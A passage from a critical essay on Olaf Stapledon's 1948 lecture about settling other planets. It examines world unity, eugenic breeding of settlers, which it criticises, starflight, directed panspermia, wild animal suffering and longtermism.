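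Most of this does not apply to the lecture. Stapledon denied that survival was the test of a good life, and said we should do our utmost to form a genuine community with any natives and to see things from their point of view. Weston's Spirit is a force that has chosen him and gives him orders, while Stapledon's is a way of living that includes respect for other persons, so anyone who murders for its sake has already abandoned it. But Stapledon also called human beings instruments of the spirit, and he set no limit on what may be done to one person or one people for the benefit of the rest. He could leave this question open because he expected the planets to be empty.

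Lewis's passage in *Perelandra* contains two objections to settling other planets that apply even if those planets are lifeless: a corrupt species would take its corruption with it, and the dream of living everywhere for ever comes from a hatred of death. The Space Review is therefore unfair to him when it suggests that his opposition may have owed more to emotion than to ethics or religion. Stapledon accepted much of the first objection, which is why he wanted people to reform before they left. But he thought they could do so by their own efforts, and Lewis did not believe they could without God.

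### Must humanity unite first?

People reached the Moon without uniting, as Clarke and Crawford both note, and the first flag they planted there was American. This is consistent with Stapledon's view, since he expected a race if humanity stayed divided. He thought a united humanity would use the planets better, but a few visits of a few days each to an uninhabited place hardly test that.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a better argument against him. It forbids any state to appropriate the Moon or another celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means, so the annexation Stapledon feared would be illegal. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the treaty during the Cold War, so rivals can agree to limit their rivalry without forming a world state. Stapledon had not considered this middle course. But it is fragile, because the treaty created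 no body to enforce it and does not clearly settle who may own minerals taken from the Moon. Competition has also returned, with the United States and China running separate programmes to land people on the Moon. China aims to do so by 2030.

Crawford would pursue unity and exploration in parallel, and thinks each could help the other. A united world would spend less on armies and could afford more spacecraft. Space travel would remind people that they are one species on a small planet, which might make a world government more acceptable. It could also provide the adventure that the philosophers William James and Bertrand Russell wanted as a substitute for war. The engineer A. V. Cleaver linked space travel with political union in a talk to the British Interplanetary Society in October 1947, a year before Stapledon's lecture.

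Crawford is right that exploration should not wait for a united world, which might never come. There is less evidence for his hope that space will unite us. People have had photographs of the whole Earth since the 1960s, and no world government is in sight. Stapledon's demand that humanity unite first makes more sense for settlement than for exploration, because explorers can go home but a settled population is very hard to remove. States should therefore agree on the rules before anyone settles, even if they never unite.

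### Tyranny and war between worlds

Stapledon feared tyranny in a world state, but he said much less about tyranny in settlements on other planets. Crawford cites a 2009 paper by the astrobiologist Charles Cockell, who warned that conditions in space may be especially likely to produce it. On a planet without breathable air, settlers would depend on whoever runs the machines that make it, and they could not leave in protest. Even if people made the air of Mars breathable, it would take millennia, so many generations would live under this threat.

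The political scientist Daniel Deudney raises a different danger in *Dark Skies* (2020). He argues that settled worlds would grow apart, biologically as well as politically, and might fight wars with weapons as destructive as diverted asteroids. This directly challenges Stapledon's commonwealth of worlds, because he wanted the settlers to grow apart and relied on imagination to keep such different races friendly.

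In 2012 Crawford had proposed something firmer, that the commonwealth should be a democratic federation in which each planet runs its own affairs and a common government prevents war between them. He quotes the American founder Alexander Hamilton, who thought the alternatives to federation were tyranny and a mass of "little, jealous, clashing, tumultuous commonwealths". A federation is probably the best answer to Deudney, but it makes Cockell's problem worse, because a government strong enough to stop a war between planets would also be strong enough to oppress them. Clarke became more doubtful with age. In his 1995 Times Higher Education review, written just after he had watched the United Nations struggle with the wars of "feral ex-countries", he called his old idea that people might manage a dozen worlds "wildly optimistic".

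### Breeding people for other planets

Stapledon did not expect ordinary human beings to settle most of these worlds. He suggested that people might be bred to live on planets that could not be made to suit them, though he thought it would work best to combine changing the planets with breeding people for them.

For Mars, Stapledon would start with Tibetans, who are used to cold, dry conditions and thin air. He thought even their specially bred descendants would lack the energy for a high civilisation unless the planet was greatly improved first. For Venus, he would start with people from the equator, and supposed that dark skin would be useful there unless clouds kept the whole planet in shade.

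Jupiter and the other giant planets were harder because of their strong gravity. Stapledon considered making people very small, but a small brain would have fewer nerve cells and so less intelligence. His alternative was a human being on four strengthened legs, with the head pushed far back to spread its weight. The front limbs could not serve as hands, so the nose would become a trunk with finger-like graspers, and two or three trunks would be better than one. The eyes would have to stick out so that *Homo Jovianus* could see where he was stepping. Clarke pointed out in the discussion that the giant planets seemed to be partly gaseous, and Jupiter in fact has no solid surface.

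Stapledon was at least partly joking, but he then warned seriously that nobody should attempt any of this without thorough knowledge of each change's indirect effects. In his view, breeders could sacrifice teeth and the hair on the head, but never intelligence, co-operativeness or the other traits he called indispensable. He warned that thoughtless "messing about" with human nature might cause humanity's "psychological and spiritual ruin".

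*Last and First Men* has an example of such effects. The Sixth Men, who live on Venus long after the massacre, create a small winged species and have to give it a smaller brain than their own. The flying people are cheerful and their society is stable for millions of years, but they lose interest in science and leave it to the infant schools. If illness keeps them on the ground for long, they become depressed and die. In the air they develop a heroic character that their makers had not foreseen.

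A member of the audience asked whether it might be better to adapt animals instead. Stapledon thought that raising them to our level first would be too great a task, and cited Huxley's view that all other species were too specialised to develop human intelligence. Yet Stapledon had written a novel, *Sirius* (1944), about a dog with artificially increased intelligence. Clarke describes the dog as trapped between two species and belonging to neither. A person bred for Jupiter might be just as lonely, at least until there were many others like them.

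R. A. Smith objected that he could feel little kinship with the stranger types of "man". Stapledon replied that he himself could accept any creature with the right values, but the objection deserved a fuller answer, because most people might not be able to do the same. Stapledon's commonwealth needs races that can enter into one another's points of view, and Smith, a sympathetic engineer, had just found this difficult with creatures described to him in a friendly lecture.

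### Eugenics, race and Europe

The plan depends on eugenics, the selective breeding of humans, so someone would have to decide, over many generations, who may have children with whom. Stapledon never said who would decide, or whether the Tibetans would have any choice. He worried that breeders might not know enough, but not about the people they bred. Yet in the same lecture he described real love as accepting another person "without wishing to impose his will on her". It is hard to see how a breeding programme could treat people this way.

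Stapledon spoke three years after the defeat of Nazi Germany, which had used ideas about heredity and race to justify sterilising hundreds of thousands of people and murdering millions. He mentioned Hitler only as the enemy who had brought Russia and the West together.

Crawford observes that genetic engineering would now replace selective breeding, and thinks we may be able to redesign people before we can alter planets. Stapledon allowed for this when he spoke of races that we might "breed, or otherwise construct". Engineering would remove the need to control whom people marry. But parents or governments would still be choosing a child's body to suit a planet, and a child built for Mars might never be able to live on Earth.

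The choice of Tibetans and equatorial peoples also treats whole populations as breeding stock, each defined by its climate. The biology is also weak. Tibetans have inherited adaptations to thin air, but the air pressure on their plateau is more than half of Earth's sea-level pressure, while on Mars it is less than one per cent. But Stapledon wanted to improve living conditions for everyone "no matter what their colour", and he nowhere said that one human race should rule another.

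His fiction is worse. In *Last and First Men*, the Jews are still outcasts under the first world state, and the narrator finds "some excuse" for the universal hatred of them, on the grounds that their intelligence has come to serve only their tribe. He also blames "misplaced humanitarianism" for letting people he considers unfit have children, and reports that Western civilisation at its height sterilised the "subnormal". The narrator's opinions may not be Stapledon's, but he speaks for the wisest species in the book, and nothing in the story contradicts him. These passages are more than incidental prejudices of the time, because race and heredity are also central to the plot, in which one human species after another breeds its successor.

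Stapledon ranked civilisations too. Near the end of the lecture, he called the Americans and the Russians "vigorous adolescents" and Europe "relatively adult", the guardian of a great tradition in a "largely barbarian world". He expected India and China to play important parts later, but thought that for the present humanity needed the European temper, particularly the British, to unite it. His political reason was that Britain was trying to combine individual liberty with economic planning and so could understand both sides in the Cold War. But Europe had started two world wars in his lifetime, and Britain still ruled much of Africa. The countries he considered grown-up had also carried out most of the conquests he did not want people to repeat on other planets.

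## Should life be spread beyond the solar system?

Stapledon's commonwealth of worlds is confined to the solar system, but he added a postscript about travel to the stars. He said it seemed "the wildest fantasy", though a far more advanced humanity might manage it by turning a whole planet into a ship. Atomic power would drive the planet away from the Sun, and the travellers would use up its substance for propulsion, steering, heat, light and food. Even the shortest voyage would take thousands or millions of years. The historian of science Steven Dick writes in *Cosmic Humanity* (2000) that the Voyager probes would need 80,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star.

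Telepathy might be a quicker way to make contact. Impressed by recent research into the paranormal, Stapledon thought it just possible that people would one day communicate telepathically with intelligent races in the remotest planetary systems. He called this a surmise "of the wildest sort", and nobody has since demonstrated telepathy reliably. Dick points out that a few people were already developing radio astronomy in 1948, apparently without Stapledon's knowledge, and radio is now the usual way to search for other civilisations.

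If contact happened, Stapledon wanted people to seek the same mutual understanding as in the commonwealth, and he imagined "some sort of cosmical community of worlds". He had described one in *Star Maker*. Centauri Dreams' *Stapledon's Hawk* (2022) quotes a passage in which a whole galaxy has become a single community in constant telepathic touch with other galaxies. The Nation's *Olaf Stapledon's Cosmology of Peace* observes that the novel dwells much more on the growth of consciousness than on technology, though it contains the first description of what are now called Dyson spheres, structures that enclose a star to capture its energy.

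### Awakening and entropy

Stapledon believed that all awakened beings must ultimately want "the fulfilment of the cosmos in cosmical awareness". In plainer terms, the universe is full of things that nobody has noticed, understood or responded to, and awakened minds want someone to experience as many of them as possible. Physics predicts that usable energy will eventually run out everywhere as entropy increases, so Stapledon saw a race between the awakening of consciousness and "eternal sleep".

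He was not confident that anyone would win it. He thought it "far more probable" than a cosmic community that distance would isolate intelligent races for ever, and he considered what would follow:

- God, or a mind outside time, might take in the experience of all the worlds together, which would achieve the goal after all.
- The universe might have no purpose, and cosmic awareness might be "only a crazy human fantasy".
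- The universe might have a purpose that human minds cannot understand and that has nothing to do with spirit. Gardeners grow cabbages to eat them, not to let them flower, and intelligent worlds might likewise have to reach only a low stage of growth before they are destroyed.
- The truth might be so far beyond us that it is wrong to say either that there is a purpose or that there isn't.

Stapledon even wondered whether the maker of the universe might also be its final product, a God "himself created by all things in the end". But he admitted these speculations were probably all beside the mark, and said our main concern must still be "life here and now".

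This retreat is consistent with the rest of the lecture, because Stapledon had already said that the worth of spirit needs no support from theories about the universe. A commonwealth of worlds would be worth having even if the cosmos had no purpose. But the postscript gives very little support for colonising the galaxy. It describes what people should aim for if they make contact with other races, which Stapledon thought they probably never would. Crawford is therefore right that Stapledon seems to have assumed other intelligent races were common, but wrong that he seems to have assumed contact was likely.

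### Clarke's two replies

Arthur C. Clarke told Stapledon that starflight, though enormously difficult, was less difficult than Stapledon had thought. Efficient atomic rockets, built in stages, could in theory exceed 90 per cent of the speed of light and reach the nearest stars in five or ten years. Less time would pass for the crew because of relativity. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, the 4.3 light-years to Alpha Centauri would take almost five years by clocks on Earth but about two by the ship's clocks.

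Thirty years later, the British Interplanetary Society published what Dick calls the first full engineering study of a starship. The ship's fusion engine would burn helium mined from Jupiter's atmosphere, and the ship would carry 450 tons to Barnard's Star, six light-years away, in 50 years. It would reach a top speed of 12 per cent of the speed of light and have no fuel left to stop. So Clarke was right that nobody needs to move a planet, but he was far too hopeful about speed, at least on this design. Stapledon had been bolder in fiction, and Crawford quotes a passage from *Star Maker* in which exploration ships reach almost half the speed of light.

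Clarke also teased Stapledon about telepathy. He said there would be nobody elsewhere in the solar system to transmit, so explorers would need clairvoyance instead. He suggested collecting mediums' descriptions of Mars before the first expedition as a fair test of clairvoyance, but feared that the Society's Technical Committee would be most annoyed if the clairvoyants reached Mars first.

In his second and more damaging reply, he doubted that human beings could ever take part in a galactic culture, even if they solved all the technical problems. He thought a dozen worlds would already be too much for us, and a galactic culture might be a thousand million times more complex. One answer is that people can belong to a society without understanding all of it, as they already do on Earth. But Stapledon wanted races to enter into one another's points of view, and no person could do this with millions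 of them. In *Star Maker* he avoided this difficulty by merging individual minds into larger ones, but in the lecture he offered no such solution for ordinary people.

Distance is another obstacle to a galactic community. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so a radio message sent from one side to the other would get a reply after 200,000 years, by which time the senders' descendants might be another species. Dick compares radio contact with the translation of Greek learning into Latin, by way of Arabic, in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Europe learned a great deal from the ancient Greeks but could not reply to them. Civilisations across the galaxy might likewise study others that no longer exist. This could enrich their understanding, but it would lack the mutual respect and adjustment that Stapledon included in the word "community". Crawford thinks a real exchange is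 possible if civilisations last for hundreds of thousands or millions of years.

### The scattering of the seed

Stapledon wanted to spread awakened minds. He rejected animals as colonists because it would be too hard to raise them to our level, which assumes that they would have to reach it. Creatures that flourished on Mars without reaching that level would have added nothing to the commonwealth.

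Stapledon had already imagined a humanity that could only send out something much simpler. In "The Last of Man", the final chapter of *Last and First Men* (online at Standard Ebooks), the eighteenth and last human species lives on Neptune. It had hoped to steer its planet to a younger star and establish a community of worlds across the galaxy. Then a disorder turns a nearby star violet and spreads to the Sun. Life anywhere near the Sun will become impossible within about thirty thousand years, and Neptune cannot get away in time.

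The Last Men decide to scatter an artificial "human seed" among the stars. They design particles so small that sunlight will push them across space, and which may combine on arrival into spores of life. Early in the century, the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius had similarly proposed that the pressure of starlight might carry bacterial spores between worlds. The Last Men's particles have a built-in bias towards intelligence, much stronger than in the matter from which life on Earth arose. The Last Men know that few if any will survive the journey, and that fewer still will land anywhere suitable. Even if some do, everything that the Last Men and earlier human species have learned will be lost.

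They find the work "almost intolerably repugnant" because they would rather spend their last years on art, philosophy and the study of the past. Twenty thousand years later, the failing Sun has wrecked their minds and their society, and fewer than twenty of the several hundred launching stations have been able to work. Scattering the seed has become their supreme religious duty, but the narrator no longer knows why. Any new life will also die in the end, so their labour will "at best sow for death an ampler harvest". He can find no rational defence of it, except perhaps that they conceived the project when they were wiser.

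The seeding is a last resort that preserves none of what the lecture values most. It continues no shared experience or community, and it does not ensure that anything will ever be aware of the universe. The Last Men are trying to preserve a small chance that minds will appear again. They do not consider what other creatures might suffer before then, although this possible suffering is now the main objection to such schemes.

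### If the galaxy is empty

Fifty years after the lecture, Dick used it as the starting point for a forecast of the next thousand years. He expects humanity to understand its place in the universe better, then to contact other intelligences, probably by radio, and finally to travel to the stars in bodies that it may have altered "along Stapledonian lines". If the galaxy turns out to be inhabited, he thinks we may join a cosmic community like Stapledon's. If not, he writes, "it is our destiny to fill the galaxy with life". He offers little argument for this last step, and having room to spread would not by itself give us a reason to go.

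Crawford tries to supply the reason, starting from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that other civilisations have had billions of years to reach the Earth but apparently never came. One explanation is that there are none, or very few. If so, the future of intelligence in our part of the galaxy depends on us. Crawford argues that people should then settle empty planets, because this would make life more diverse and creative and give the universe more chances to know itself while the stars still shine. He quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote in *Cosmos* (1980) that we have a duty to survive, owed to the cosmos as well as to ourselves.

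To say that the universe knows itself is a figure of speech, meaning that some small parts of it, such as astronomers, know about other parts. Astronomers can learn a good deal from home, so knowledge alone does not require people to live everywhere. Crawford also departs from Stapledon when he says that the number of civilisations may matter more than any link between them, but a million isolated worlds might all make the same discoveries. His argument about diversity is better, and the settlers' common ancestry would make that diversity easier to share.

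In a later paper, *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015), Crawford asks whether we might have a moral duty to spread life to places that have none, in case there is no life anywhere else. This is a different proposal because it concerns life itself, not only minds.

### Directed panspermia

People could carry out such a duty without leaving home. Directed panspermia means deliberately sending living organisms to lifeless worlds so that life can evolve there. *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022) describes one method, in which lasers would push a light probe with a sail to high speed and a magnetic or electric sail would slow it down at its destination. In *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (2016), the physicist Claudius Gros proposes sending robotic probes to planets that will be habitable only for a while, where they would make microbes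 in an automated gene laboratory and release them. He says the project is not primarily for human benefit.

Sivula sets out the case for seeding like this:

1. The Earth can sustain life for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, but life could last much longer around other stars, some of which will shine for trillions of years.
2. Life is valuable in itself, or at least it is better that life exists than that it does not.
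3. Life may be rare in our galaxy.
4. Humanity may destroy itself before it gets round to seeding other planets.

**Conclusion:** humanity has a duty to spread life to other solar systems, unless something outweighs it.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Sivula supports it with an adapted thought experiment in which the last person alive knows that all other life will soon die painlessly and could save some of it, but doesn't bother. Most of us feel that this would be wrong, but we may be thinking of forests and whales. The feeling is weaker if the person could save only a flask of bacteria.

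The chemist Michael Mautner, in *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009), takes the premise much further. He argues that all organisms behave as if their purpose were to survive and multiply, and that humans, as living things, share this purpose. He suggests measuring the amount of life in kilogram-years, the mass of living matter multiplied by how long it exists. On this measure, a tonne of bacteria counts for as much as a tonne of people, although Mautner adds that quality matters and that we may wish to favour conscious life. He infers too quickly what people ought to do from what organisms do. Stapledon rejected that inference when he denied that survival was the test of a good life.

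Stapledon's theories of value have different implications for seeding other planets with microbes. In 1929 he held that it was good for any organism, even an amoeba, to fulfil its tendencies, so seeding would have some value immediately. In the lecture, he held that value depends on conscious minds, so microbes would matter only as possible ancestors of such minds.

On Earth, the evolution from microbes to minds involved hundreds of millions of years of animals eating one another. Sivula notes that a bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs in a season. If the number of frogs stays steady, nearly all of these offspring must die before they breed. Many die before they can feel anything, but many of the rest starve or are eaten. If most sentient animals have lives like this, wild nature may contain more suffering than happiness, and seeding a planet with life would create another such world.

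Gary O'Brien argues in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2022) that the structural features of natural selection that explain why there is so much suffering on Earth would also operate on a seeded planet. He also argues, without relying on adding up pleasure and pain, that those who create sentient beings have duties to them, as parents do to children. Nobody could fulfil those duties to animals that evolve light-years away, long after the senders are dead.

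Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, call for a temporary moratorium on seeding other worlds with life. Sandberg, in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, explains that one of them leans towards valuing life for its own sake and the other towards valuing only how living beings feel, which gives their agreement some weight. The technology might be cheap: they consider a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried spores sufficient, and Sandberg thinks small nations or rich individuals could soon afford to send one. But waiting also reduces the number of worlds that life could reach. In passages that Centauri Dreams quotes and summarises, they calculate that the expansion of the universe carries three galaxies, with about a billion potentially habitable planets, permanently out of our reach each year.

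A century's delay would put about three hundred galaxies out of reach, but billions would remain, whereas a seeded biosphere could never be recalled. The best argument against waiting is Sivula's fourth premise, that humanity may not be around later to act, yet even he concludes that we should abstain until we know more about suffering. Centauri Dreams objects that all life involves suffering and that we choose to live anyway. But we make that choice for ourselves, usually with other people to help us, while a young frog can't make it and has no such help. The argument from suffering therefore counts less against Stapledon's commonwealth, whose settlers could look after one another, though anyone who filled a remade planet with wild animals would have to answer it.

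### Eighty million generations

Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, has made the argument about how much lies ahead familiar. Stapledon made a version of it in 1948. He counted 20,000 past generations and expected 80 million more, at 25 years each, which is 4,000 future generations for every past one. Estimates of how long the Earth will remain habitable have since fallen. Dick gives 1.1 billion years before the Sun makes it too hot for life, or 44 million generations. That is still 2,200 for every past one on Stapledon's count, so the lower estimate makes little difference to the argument.

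Longtermists share his fear that humanity could lose this future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. Two of Stapledon's three futures, annihilation and the ant-state, would qualify. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century is one in six. His title matches Stapledon's image of a river at a precipice. But Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then reflect at length on what to do with its future, while Stapledon thought humanity would not be safe until it had the right values. Ord's approach is more practical, because rivals can agree to avoid a nuclear war without agreeing on what life is for. Its weakness is that a society might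 make itself safe in a way that stopped anyone from reflecting, as the ant-state could.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argues that each year's delay in colonising the universe prevents an enormous number of happy lives. He nevertheless concludes that utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, should care more about safety than speed. If the future could last a billion years, and each year is worth the same, then raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase to argue for longtermism now typically mean the loss from a failed or flawed expansion, not a late one.

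Stapledon wanted more kinds of awareness and did not count lives at all. Nothing in the lecture suggests that he saw delay as a loss, and he thought it "far best for man to postpone" exploiting other planets until conditions on Earth were much better. Suppose people could choose between a hundred planets that share one way of life and ten planets that each have their own, with everyone equally happy. A utilitarian would choose the hundred, while Stapledon would presumably choose the ten, provided that their inhabitants could understand one another. His choice avoids the dreary conclusion that the best future is the most crowded one, but it gives no weight to the people on the other ninety planets, who would have been glad to live.

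Stapledon also left out animals. O'Brien (2024) finds the same gap in longtermism and argues that its basic case applies to animals at least as well as to humans. If O'Brien is right, the quality of the future depends partly on animals, which will never join a commonwealth of worlds.

### Influence or resemblance?

The evidence for the lecture's influence is too thin to conclude that Stapledon founded a tradition. Dick and Crawford quote it and build on it. Centauri Dreams quotes its description of the commonwealth and adds that Clarke and C. S. Lewis both acknowledged a debt to Stapledon, but that debt was to his novels. No citation of the lecture by Bostrom, Ord or the writers on directed panspermia has been found. Mautner traces the discussion of life in space back to the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and also cites the physicist Freeman Dyson. Dyson credited Stapledon's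 novel *Star Maker* with the idea of the Dyson sphere, so some of Stapledon's thinking may have reached later writers through him, though not from the lecture. Crawford suggests that Sagan was "quite possibly influenced" by Stapledon but gives no evidence.

The likenesses could plausibly have arisen without Stapledon's influence. In *Making history cosmic, making cosmic history*, Moynihan (2022) traces the idea that life's survival beyond the Earth might be good for the cosmos as well as for humanity. He argues that people could think this only after science had shown that the universe has a real history, in which some things happen for the first time and some opportunities never return. In an eternal universe, life lost in one place would always turn up in another. Once astronomers had shown that the stars had a beginning and would have an end, anyone who cared about minds or life could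 work out that there was limited time to spread them. Stapledon drew this conclusion early and vividly, but later writers could have reached it from the same astronomy.
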